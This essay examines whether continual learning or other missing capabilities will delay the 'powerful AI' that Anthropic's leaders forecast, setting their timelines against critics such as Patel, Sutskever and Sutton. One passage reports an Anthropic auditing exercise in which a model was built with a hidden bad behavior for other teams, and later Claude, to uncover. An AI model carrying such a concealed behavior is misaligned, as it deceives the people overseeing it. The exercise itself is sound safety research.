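# What Anthropic's leaders say about whether missing capabilities delay powerful AI

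## What Anthropic means by powerful AI and when it has expected it

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, said in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It uses the term for a system at least as good as Nobel Prize winners across most fields. Critics reply that today's models lack something essential, above all the ability to keep learning on the job, and that this will delay powerful AI by years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks no missing ability has to delay it.

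### How models learn

A large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, is a huge collection of numbers called weights, which its developers set in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text by training on trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In reinforcement learning, or RL, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as competition mathematics or programming problems, and the training procedure rewards success, which makes whatever worked more likely next time. The weights ordinarily stay fixed after the developers release the model.

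In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared language models with the video editors he employs. A new editor may be of limited use in the first week, he said, but over six months learns what the audience likes, what the boss likes and how to balance the two. A language model does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, but Patel said he has no continuing way to coach it as he would a person. The ability he finds missing is called continual learning, which means a model's lasting improvement from its own experience after release.

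Models have a short-lived substitute, in-context learning. A model given a style guide and fifty corrected edits will adapt to them for the length of the session, with no change to its weights. The adaptation is lost when the session ends, unless someone supplies the material again. The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, limits how much it can learn this way. Amodei mentioned million-token windows to Patel and estimated that he would need days or weeks to read a million words. He likened in-context learning to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term".

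A bottleneck argument is the claim that one missing ability will delay powerful AI, however fast other abilities improve. Continual learning is the ability most often named. Some people expect AI to speed up AI progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

Amodei's dates for powerful AI don't include the time needed for diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and the economy once it exists. He told Patel that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow powerful AI after one year, two, or at a stretch five. He gave this as his reason for buying less computing power than his forecast seems to call for. Even if a company is right about the technology, it goes bankrupt if it commits to $1 trillion a year of computing and takes in $800 billion.

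### The definition

Amodei set out the standard definition of powerful AI, a list of properties, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the good that AI might do. He chose the term "powerful AI" because he dislikes the more common term AGI (artificial general intelligence).

The first item on his list is intelligence. The model must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult codebases from scratch.

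It must also have every interface available to a person working remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Amodei requires it to use these to take and give directions, order materials and direct experiments with a skill "exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". This is a strict requirement, because a system that could prove great theorems but used spreadsheets badly would not meet it.

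Amodei's description also includes autonomy. The model can be given tasks that take hours, days or weeks and does them as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025) that Amodei could mean weeks of an experienced person's time or weeks of the model's own. These readings differ greatly, because a model running nonstop for one week at ten times human speed does 1,680 hours of work at human pace, or 42 ordinary working weeks.

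The model does not need a body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, a number Amodei matched to the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except when it has to wait for the physical world or for slower software. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some specially trained for particular jobs. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

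Amodei's list does not include continual learning. He thought powerful AI would probably resemble today's language models, but that it might have a different architecture, combine several models or be trained differently. A critic who thinks powerful AI must be able to learn on the job therefore has to show that a model without this ability would fail one of the listed criteria. The most likely candidates are working independently for weeks and outperforming the most capable people at everything they do on a computer.

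### The forecasts

In the 2024 essay, Amodei discussed the date in one sentence and then set the subject aside. He thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but also wrote that "there are also ways it could take much longer". He did not give a most likely date or a probability.

Anthropic used firmer wording five months later, on 6 March 2025, when it sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its recommendations for a national AI plan. In the announcement on its website, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this expectation to Amodei's essay, which contains no such sentence. In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) was more cautious about the date, anticipating that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and pointing to the essay for a fuller treatment. But in the introduction to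 the same document, it stated without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. Greenblatt took that to imply a probability of perhaps 80%.

Anthropic's firmer date also applies to a somewhat easier goal than Amodei's, although the company kept the phrase about a country of geniuses. Both March documents describe abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, whereas Amodei had described a model smarter than they are. Their list of properties leaves out the millions of copies, the speed, and the ability to outperform the most capable humans at all computer work.

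At about the same time, Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Greenblatt judged in November 2025 that the 90% forecast had not come true, and he knew of no other prediction from Anthropic about what should happen by early 2026 if powerful AI was on schedule. By February 2026, Amodei considered the forecast fulfilled "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and called it a very weak criterion.

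In January 2026, Amodei (2026) repeated his definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI. He wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or else "considerably further out". He said he had already written this in 2024, but counting from January 2026 instead of October 2024 moves the end of the two-year range from October 2026 to January 2028. Later in the essay, he saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few years.

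A month later, Amodei told Patel he was 90% confident that the country of geniuses would exist within ten years. He assigned about half of the remaining 10% to shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the other half to doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check. His examples of such tasks were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel. Later in the conversation he put the ten-year figure at "99%, 95%", which lowers the chance of failure from 10% to between 1% and 5%.

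He claimed much less about the near term. Patel had asked in what year an AI that had worked with him for six months would satisfy him as much as a human editor who had done the same. Amodei tied his answer to the country of geniuses, and his hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", was that it would take one to two years, maybe one to three. Taken at face value, this gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by early 2028 or early 2029. He also saw "a good chance" that continual learning would be solved within a year or two, but doubted that powerful AI would have to wait for it. He restated his 2024 forecast as "2026, maybe 2027", again more firmly than in the original, and added that he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two.

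In the most recent of these statements, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote: "If these scaling laws continue for only a year or two longer", then "we are likely to get" powerful AI. Scaling laws are observed patterns in which models improve predictably as developers add computing power. His prediction applies only if scaling continues. It is also a strong claim about the bottleneck argument, because it implies that continued scaling would probably be enough, whatever today's models lack.

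| Statement | Wording | Dates implied | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | "as early as 2026" | 2026 at the earliest | none |
| Anthropic, submission, March 2025 | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | late 2026 at the earliest | none |
| Anthropic, announcement, March 2025 | "late 2026 or early 2027" | October 2026 to April 2027 | January 2027 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "as little as 1–2 years away" | 2027 at the earliest | none |
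| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | "one to two, maybe more like one to three" | February 2027 to February 2028 or 2029 | August 2027 or February 2028 |
| Amodei, June 2026 | "a year or two longer" | June 2027 to June 2028 | December 2027 |

If late 2026 begins in October and early 2027 ends with April, as Greenblatt also reads it, the midpoint of the June 2026 window is about eleven months later than that of the window Anthropic announced in March 2025. The two statements were fifteen months apart, so the expected arrival of powerful AI came only about four months closer in that time. In January, February and June of 2026, Amodei said powerful AI was roughly one to two years away, so the expected dates moved later as time passed. These phrases are imprecise, and eleven months is within the error Amodei allowed himself. Still, taken literally, the June window opens after the March 2025 window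 has closed.

### Whose forecast it is

Anthropic gave the March 2025 dates as a company, using "we" in a statement about its advice to the government. The three dated statements from 2026 in the table are Amodei's own, two from essays on his personal website and one from a podcast.

Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, endorsed the original window in the month it appeared. "We have this notion that in late 2026, or early 2027" such systems will exist, he said in an interview that the software developer Willison quoted from *Politico*. Willison remarked that he tends to ignore such talk from labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that he takes Clark more seriously because of his newsletter. According to Redwood Research, Clark confirmed in September 2025 that something like this was still Anthropic's view. Greenblatt therefore treated the forecast as official,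 the only official one he knew of from any AI company. He himself gave powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of about 6%. He knew of nobody at Anthropic apart from Amodei and Clark who expected it so soon, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later.

Clark's own estimates from 2026 are less confident. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he put the odds of an AI system being able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved at roughly 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by 2027. A country of geniuses that surpasses Nobel Prize winners at programming and engineering ought to be able to do that. If it can, Clark cannot consistently have put the odds of powerful AI by 2027 above 30%, and "we expect" describes such odds poorly. In a talk at Oxford in May 2026, he also predicted a discovery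 worthy of a Nobel Prize within a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026), but he meant one made by people and AI working together, which is a much weaker prediction than powerful AI.

Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as the core of the business plan, meaning AI that builds better AI. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

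## Why Anthropic's leaders think no missing capability need cause a delay

Amodei's belief that scaling today's models can probably produce powerful AI is older than Anthropic. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Patel in February 2026 that he still holds that hypothesis.

### The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis

The document covered AI in general. At the time, researchers worked on robotics, reasoning and game-playing as separate problems. Amodei argued that clever new methods matter very little and that only a few things matter much. He thinks he listed seven. The first five, as he recalled them to Patel, were:

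1. the amount of raw computing power;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality and breadth of the data;
4. the length of training;
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or, in RL, reaching a goal.

The last two concerned normalization and conditioning, techniques that keep the numbers inside a model stable so that training runs smoothly. The computer scientist Rich Sutton made much the same argument a couple of years later in his essay "The Bitter Lesson".

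Abilities such as reasoning or learning on the job would appear once a developer supplies enough of the right inputs, and none of the seven inputs is itself an ability. So when a critic points out that models can't do something, Amodei suspects that they lacked enough computing power, suitable data or a good objective, and he expects developers to supply what was missing.

He cited reasoning as a precedent on Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology Podcast in July 2025 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He recalled that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier but "turned out just to be RL" (reinforcement learning), in which developers let models write out their working on math problems and trained them on the results.

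A skeptic could use the same example against Amodei, since RL was a change of method that somebody had to make work on language models. The hypothesis can account for RL because its list includes a scalable objective, but it could account for almost any successful method that way. Amodei told Kantrowitz that every new Claude model includes some new methods, and he expected scale "plus a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve continual learning. He doubts that any missing idea is so hard to find that the field must wait years for it.

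He also gave a 20 to 25% chance that models would stop improving at some point in the following two years, perhaps for lack of data or computing power, or for reasons nobody understands.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helped discover the scaling laws for pre-training. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a June 2025 talk to startup founders, Kaplan (2025) argued that RL follows similar trends. As an early example, he cited Andy Jones, who worked alone with perhaps a single chip to train models to play the board game Hex and found that their playing strength followed remarkably straight trend lines. Amodei cites results from other companies in which scores on math contests rise log-linearly with training, meaning that each doubling of training adds about the same number of points, and says Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of RL tasks. Patel objected that RL,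 unlike pre-training, has no publicly known scaling law, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

### The parallel with GPT-2

Patel also asked Amodei why companies now build practice environments to teach models to use Excel, Slack or a web browser, if the models will soon learn such things as they work, the way people do. Patel traced this objection to Sutton.

Amodei answered by comparing GPT-1 with GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about a billion words of literary text, which he remembered as fan fiction. Getting better at predicting such a narrow collection did not make a model much better at predicting other kinds of text. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the model trained on this broader data began to generalize. Amodei recalled showing it a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern by doing a crude linear regression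 on numbers it had never seen.

He thinks RL is now going through the same change. Developers began with math contests, moved on to code and are adding many other tasks. They want enough variety for models to handle tasks they weren't trained on. They aren't trying to cover every office skill, just as pre-training never covered every possible sentence.

Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, drew the same parallel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a conversation he and his colleague Trenton Bricken had with Patel on 22 May 2025. He had some early evidence from an exercise in which one Anthropic team built a model with a hidden bad behavior and gave other teams three days to find it. Bricken later gave Claude the investigators' tools, and Claude found the behavior too, although Anthropic had never used RL to train it for such work. Bricken was less impressed by how models generalize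 backtracking, the habit of abandoning one approach and trying another.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because GPT-2's hugely varied training text was already on the web and cost almost nothing, while somebody has to build each RL task and a way to grade it. Douglas thinks companies could afford to build these tasks even if models generalized less well than hoped. He told Patel that current algorithms "are sufficient to automate white collar work" given enough of the right data. Bricken expected this automation within five years, even if developers had to teach models each task individually, because collecting the data would cost little compared with the salaries at stake.

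That argument doesn't depend on continual learning, but it doesn't extend to powerful AI. A model trained on records of how accountants work might become competent at accounting. To surpass the best people in a field, a model would have to find better methods for itself, as DeepMind's Go-playing programs did through RL. Douglas noted that this requires a clean signal of success.

### Whether powerful AI needs continual learning

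Amodei says that powerful AI may not need continual learning, that researchers will probably achieve it soon anyway, and that coding agents already do without it. These claims are easy to confuse, but each could be true even if the others were false.

He began his case that powerful AI may not need it by asking Kantrowitz to imagine a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who can't read new textbooks or absorb any new information. That would be difficult, he said, but ten million such people would still make a lot of breakthroughs. The example is a good reason to expect frozen models to have large effects, but a weaker reason to expect them to meet his definition of powerful AI, since he granted that other people could do some things these scientists couldn't.

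By February 2026 he had gone further, saying that models' breadth of knowledge might be enough to make them better than people at everything. He said a pre-trained model already knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and low-pass filters. In his view, this breadth and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses. He wasn't sure, and said there might be gaps. He was certain only that today's approach could generate trillions of dollars in revenue.

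How much a model can learn in context depends on how much material fits in its context window. Amodei's estimate that a million words would take him days or weeks to read is about right. At 250 words a minute, a typical adult pace, a million words take 67 hours, or a little over eight working days without a break. A million-token window holds about 750,000 words of English, which would take about six days. Patel's editors, however, improve over six months. Someone who spent every working hour of those six months reading would cover nearly 16 million words, about twenty times what a million-token window holds. Employees read less than that, but they also learn by watching, listening and practicing.

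Amodei's remedy is a longer context window. He told Kantrowitz there was no reason in machine learning why models could not take in 100 million words, roughly what he thought a person hears in a lifetime. That looks low, since over eighty years it comes to about 3,400 words a day, less than half an hour of talk. Still, 100 million words would take more than three years to read full-time, which is plenty for learning most jobs.

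Amodei calls lengthening context windows an engineering problem because he thinks the methods already exist. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache so that it can refer back to them. The cache grows with the text and takes up scarce memory on the chips. Developers have to find room for it and train the model on long texts. Patel pointed out that windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo, then stayed in roughly the same range for two years, and that people report worse results with much longer ones. Amodei, who admitted that he no longer follows the details, suggested that quality drops when developers train a model on short texts and then offer it for long ones.

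The record up to early 2026 gives Patel's point some support. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, by then an old model, could hold about 2 million tokens, and several companies were offering windows of 1 to 2 million. A window of 100 million words would be more than sixty times as long as the largest of these, so reaching it could take years even if the problem is purely one of engineering.

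### Whether continual learning is hard to achieve

In the July 2025 interview, Amodei said there was already "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer places this remark in August, but Fortune (2025) dates the interview to 30 July. He didn't describe the evidence, but he sketched a possible approach in which a model learns through two loops, an inner one within a single episode of work and an outer one across many episodes.

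In February 2026 he told Patel there was a good chance of a solution within a year or two, but the only method he described was, again, a longer context window. If a longer window counts as a solution, his prediction is easier to fulfill than it sounds. A model with an enormous window could use a year of corrections as long as somebody kept the record and paid to have it reread, but the model's weights would not have changed since its release.

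Douglas went further on the No Priors podcast in late 2025, predicting that continual learning would get solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction*. That deadline is now a few weeks off, and it is not clear from the prediction what would count as satisfying. In May 2025 he had been more tentative, telling Patel that learning on the job would "start to happen over the next year or two". At the time, he was unsure whether a capable model with written notes would be enough or whether developers would have to update the weights for each user. He said they had explored only the notes so far.

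Douglas thought the difficulty was more social than technical, but he also described a technical one. When Claude's code is 90% right, he sometimes closes the suggestion and pastes in the part he wants. A system that learned from his clicks would wrongly learn that the suggestion had failed. People correct each other in words and give reasons. To learn from ordinary use, a model needs a reliable way to turn such corrections into training.

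### What coding agents do without it

Amodei's best evidence comes from programming. He told Patel that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code. He also said that people who complain about Claude Code, the company's coding agent, have bigger complaints than its lack of a year's experience at their firm.

Patel replied that software is a special case, because the codebase serves as a written memory that few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his own view, arguing that if reading the codebase gives a model what it needs, the model has done in one session what takes a new engineer six months. Much of what we call learning on the job would then be just getting information.

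This is persuasive for jobs that leave thorough records. Amodei imagined a model that would learn to edit Patel's videos by studying past interviews, the history of edits and the reactions on Twitter, and by asking Patel and his staff questions. It could learn a good deal about their tastes this way. But an editor also learns by cutting a clip, seeing it flop and cutting the next one differently. To do the same, a model has to keep track of its own attempts. Anthropic's agents were already doing some of this in 2025. Kaplan said Claude 4 could save notes as files and retrieve them after filling its context window. The show notes to The MAD Podcast's *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth* (2025), another interview with Douglas, attribute the coherence of 30-hour coding sessions to self-correction and memory systems.

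The overall gain was modest when Amodei spoke to Patel. He guessed that coding models were speeding up the work by 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, and expected the figure to keep rising.

### Where his colleagues differ

Kaplan also thinks that what remains before human-level AI may be "relatively simple". But he lists organizational knowledge first among the things models still need. He said they should not start as a blank slate but should learn to work in a company with the context of someone who has been there for years. He then lists memory for long tasks and better oversight of work that is hard to grade. A long enough context window might supply the organizational knowledge, in which case he and Amodei agree on the substance. Even so, Kaplan considers something necessary that is very close to what Amodei thinks powerful AI may not need.

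Jack Clark's doubts are about AI's originality. He gave 60% odds of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 in *Automating AI Research* (2026), an essay in his newsletter, Import AI. Replying to a reader there, he wrote that he was very confident of huge further improvements in engineering, but that the evidence was thin for "big paradigm-shifting insights". He thinks few such insights are needed. According to The Decoder, he considers most AI research "meat and potatoes" work, such as debugging and adjusting parameters, which models already do well, though none had yet produced anything comparable to the transformer, the design on which today's language models rest. AI systems can help to develop continual learning, the capability critics say is missing, if it requires only engineering, but their lack of originality could delay it if it requires an idea on the scale of the transformer.

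### Leaving it out for safety

Amodei has also suggested that developers might choose to leave out continual learning. In February 2026 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that today's agents are easier to keep aligned, or faithful to their developers' intended values, because their weights are fixed. Millions of copies may meet millions of different situations, but "it's like it's the same person". He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems and doubted it was necessary. Perhaps, he said, "the way we make these A.I. systems safe" is by not including it. He was skeptical about an international agreement to avoid a single path of development like this one, but thought the idea was at least not "dead on arrival".

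According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi is concerned that if a model keeps learning after release, the safety tests it passed beforehand may no longer be valid. Giving up continual learning, as Amodei suggests, would sacrifice little only if he is right that powerful AI doesn't need it. If he is wrong, giving up continual learning would also mean giving up or postponing powerful AI. Anthropic had not done so, since he told Patel in the same month that the company was working on continual learning.

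### The gaps Amodei concedes

One missing capability is hard-to-verify work, such as writing novels, which accounts for half of Amodei's doubt that powerful AI will arrive within ten years. Models have made less progress on this work because, unlike code, it has no quick test that RL can use to reward them. Amodei told Kantrowitz that this was "very much a temporary obstacle", and told Patel he was almost sure it would be overcome, because Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from tasks it can verify to tasks it can't. If he is wrong, he expects models to master all verifiable tasks but only some of the others. In 2025, Douglas thought AI was more likely to do Nobel-level science than to write a Pulitzer-winning novel, because progress in scientific work can be checked at more points.

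Computer use is the other gap, and Amodei said it was actually blocking deployment. The video editor he imagined would do everything through a screen, and his definition of powerful AI requires a model to outperform the most capable people at work done that way. He recalled scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, rising from about 15% when Anthropic first released the feature in late 2024 to between 65 and 70% in early 2026. He said computer use still had to reach a point of reliability. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks would complete five independent tasks in a row only about one time in six. Douglas told Patel in May 2025 that he would be "extremely surprised" if even reasonably robust computer-use agents did not exist a year later. He said their absence would lengthen his timeline, unless the reason was that everyone had concentrated on software engineering.

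## The case that missing capabilities will cause a delay, and Anthropic's replies

Patel set out the best-known case for a delay in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast's website. It appeared eight months before he argued with Amodei about the subject in February 2026.

### Why Patel expects a delay

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show by cleaning up automatic transcripts, picking clips to post and writing essays with him passage by passage. Models should do best on tasks like these, which are short, self-contained and entirely text, but he rated the models five out of ten. He thinks employees become useful because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practice, while a model's user can do little except rewrite the instructions.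 He doesn't think a lack of intelligence is the main problem.

He compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes became.

The analogy is a little unfair, since playing the saxophone depends on breath and fingers, which are hard to describe in text. Patel's attempts at writing with a model suggest that text can convey a good deal of taste. The model's first few paragraphs would be bad, but after he rewrote one and showed it the result, its next suggestions would be good. But the improvement disappeared when the session ended.

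Patel's rating of models has also gone up, reaching about seven out of ten for picking clips by February 2026. These ratings are one person's impressions of slightly different tasks, but even if nobody can coach a model, the work may still improve if its maker replaces it with a stronger one every few months. However, some of the missing three points may reflect a lack of knowledge about Patel and his audience, which a stronger general model wouldn't have either.

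Patel said he would take an even bet on 2028 for an AI that could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing people for missing invoices. He would take the same bet on 2032 for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. Amodei's hunch on nearly the same test was three to five years earlier.

Patel disagreed with Douglas and Bricken, the Anthropic researchers who thought companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if algorithms stopped improving. He thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away if progress stopped in June 2025. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because the model couldn't learn what he liked.

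Patel also doubted their forecast of reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did a task correctly, which slows training. There is no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet. Simple ideas also take a long time to get working. By his count, two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the idea of training on checkable math and coding problems looks obvious in retrospect.

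Greenblatt, the Redwood Research analyst, replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that RL differs from human learning only in degree. He argued that a model, like a person, can notice that something went well or badly and adjust, though it judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each attempt. He thought both weaknesses were shrinking. He also guessed that fine-tuning with a bit of RL would fix Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. A contributor to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, also replied, and expected superhuman AI programmers by about early 2028. The contributor predicted that these programmers would speed up research so much that the learning ability Patel expected in 2032 would also arrive in 2028.

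Patel expects the delay to end abruptly. Once models can learn on the job, their copies can pool what they learn, so one AI is in effect learning every job in the economy. He thinks this AI might quickly become a superintelligence, even without further improvements in algorithms.

### Sutskever and Sutton

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks Patel is right to stress continual learning. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning instead. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old whom people send off to become a programmer or a doctor. Amodei, by contrast, hopes models will know so much at release that they need to learn less afterward.

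Sutskever also doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described asking a model to fix a bug, which it does but introduces a second one. When told about the second, it apologizes and brings back the first. He expected AI that learns like a person to arrive in five to twenty years, or 2030 at the earliest. If he is right, powerful AI can arrive when Amodei predicts only if it doesn't need to learn that way.

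Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a deeper objection. Amodei cites Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" as close to his own hypothesis, but Sutton thinks language models are the wrong starting point. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (September 2025) that they learn what a person would say in a given situation, while an animal learns by acting and seeing what happens. In his view, a language model has no goal in the world, so it can't find out from a conversation whether it said the right thing, and an unexpected reply doesn't change it. He added that the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, especially the habits of particular clients and colleagues.

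Patel objected that models trained with RL to solve olympiad problems do seem to have a goal, and that they could be the starting point for a system that learns from experience. Sutton answered that mathematicians can calculate consequences, whereas an agent in the physical world has to discover them. He saw no reason in principle against starting from human knowledge, but said that researchers who did so had always lost to those with more scalable methods. His complaint about goals seems to me weaker now that companies put so much effort into RL, but his complaint that learning stops at release is as strong as before.

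He and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Javed said this is hard because updating a model on a single new example damages what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. As he understands it, the coding company Cursor avoids the damage by pooling data from many users and updating its shared models in batches, but this doesn't let an individual user teach the model something specific.

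Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning speed, so that most barely change, and keep adding new units with random weights for the model to use. Javed doesn't think anyone could apply this to an existing model, so a company would have to train a new one from scratch. Still, he and Sutton hope to have much better continual learning in a couple of years. That is about the same as Amodei's date, although Sutton rejects Amodei's approach.

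### Why models need so much data

Models train on trillions of words, far more than people learn from. Even one trillion tokens, or about 750 billion words, is 7,500 times the 100 million words that Amodei thinks a person hears in a lifetime. He told Patel that this gap is a genuine puzzle but probably doesn't matter.

His explanation is that a model starts from random weights, whereas evolution has already given the brain much of its structure. Pre-training therefore supplies some of what people get from evolution and some of what they learn over a lifetime. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

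Sutskever had given Patel a reason to doubt this three months earlier. Evolution may explain why a teenager can learn to drive in ten hours, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years. It can't easily explain how people learn math and programming, which are much too recent. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning, though he allowed that neurons might also do more computing than we think. I find Sutskever more convincing on the cause of the gap.

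Amodei may still be right that the inefficiency often doesn't matter, because a developer trains a model once and millions of copies share the result. This works well where data is plentiful, but a model can't learn one employer's preferences from any amount of web text. For those, Amodei relies on in-context learning, so his reply depends on how much a model can learn within its context window.

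Greenblatt's figures suggest how much a solution would improve models. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. He thought a model that used all that computing as efficiently as a person does would be vastly superhuman almost at once.

### Practice environments, codebases and long contexts

Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the companies' heavy spending on RL environments fits badly with short timelines. Amodei's reply, which draws a parallel with GPT-2, is reasonable. Also, a company that has to sell products this year would build the environments even if it expected to have a model that learns better next year.

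But it commits Amodei to predicting that models with enough practice will cope with tools and tasks they have never seen. In late 2025, Sutskever had the impression that models did very well on hard tests but much less well in real use. He suspected that researchers choose training tasks with the tests in mind. He compared the models to a student who does very well at competitive programming after practicing for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who also does very well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

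Patel added in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that every job involves a hundred small judgments a day that change from day to day, so no preset collection of skills can automate even one job. This is a good argument against Bricken's plan to teach models each task individually, but a weaker one against Amodei's plan, which depends on generalization.

Amodei has a stronger reply on programming, where reading the codebase can replace months of learning on the job. Greenblatt's experience fits this. In mid-2025 he thought models fell short at software work mainly because they were poor agents or got confused, and seldom because they couldn't learn on the job.

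Yet Patel had found a problem even in coding. When a session gets long, Claude Code compresses it into a summary. Afterward it would often undo an optimization that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. A codebase has the same weakness wherever programmers record what they decided but not why. Amodei's reply offers little for other jobs, because they leave much thinner records.

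Amodei's answer about long contexts has the least support. He says models handle them badly when developers train on short ones. Patel started to ask whether training on longer texts would leave room for fewer examples, but dropped the question before Amodei could answer. The question is serious because a budget of one trillion tokens covers a million examples of a million tokens each, but only 10,000 examples of 100 million tokens each.

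Reading a longer context also takes more computation. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a context 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. Developers have designs that need less computation, and Amodei may be right that only engineering remains, but he gave Patel no measurements.

Patel also asked why continual learning should be the last missing piece. He argued that few people talked about it until models passed other tests and still weren't as useful as expected, so solving it might reveal another missing capability. Amodei replied that supposed barriers have usually disappeared as models grew. Critics once said, for example, that models could handle syntax but not meaning, or that they couldn't reason. He granted that some barriers are real and that continual learning might be one.

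In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within three years it would be hard to tell a model from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel thinks that came true, but he had assumed such a system could also automate much of white-collar work, and it couldn't.

### What a video editor knows

Amodei expects a model to learn the video editor's job from existing records and by asking questions. Finished episodes and the comments on them would teach it a lot about Patel's audience, but they wouldn't include the clips an editor tried and dropped. The edit history might include those clips, if the team kept it, but probably not the reasons for dropping them. Patel could explain some of his reasons if the model asked. He may discover other preferences only when he sees a cut he dislikes.

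So Amodei's answer assumes that most of the knowledge a job requires is already in files or that people can explain it when asked. How true this is depends on the employer. When Patel was writing essays, one rewritten paragraph was enough to improve a model's suggestions, so Amodei's approach would be much more promising for a team that saved every rough cut next to the corrected version.

His answer is also partly circular. Patel asked when a model would be able to do the job, and Amodei said the country of geniuses would do it by using a computer well. This describes how powerful AI might edit videos, but it gives little reason to think today's methods will produce powerful AI.

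By September 2026, Patel's team was using an AI agent in production. In a sponsor's message published with *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that when his editor posts a rough cut, the agent opens the transcript and matches his notes to the moments they refer to. Even as advertised, the agent does an assistant's work, and the editor still makes the cut.

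### What would slow powerful AI down after it arrives

Amodei doesn't deny that bottlenecks exist. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and listed five things that limit what it can do:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and animals age at their own pace;
- a lack of data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and few accelerator results to choose between them;
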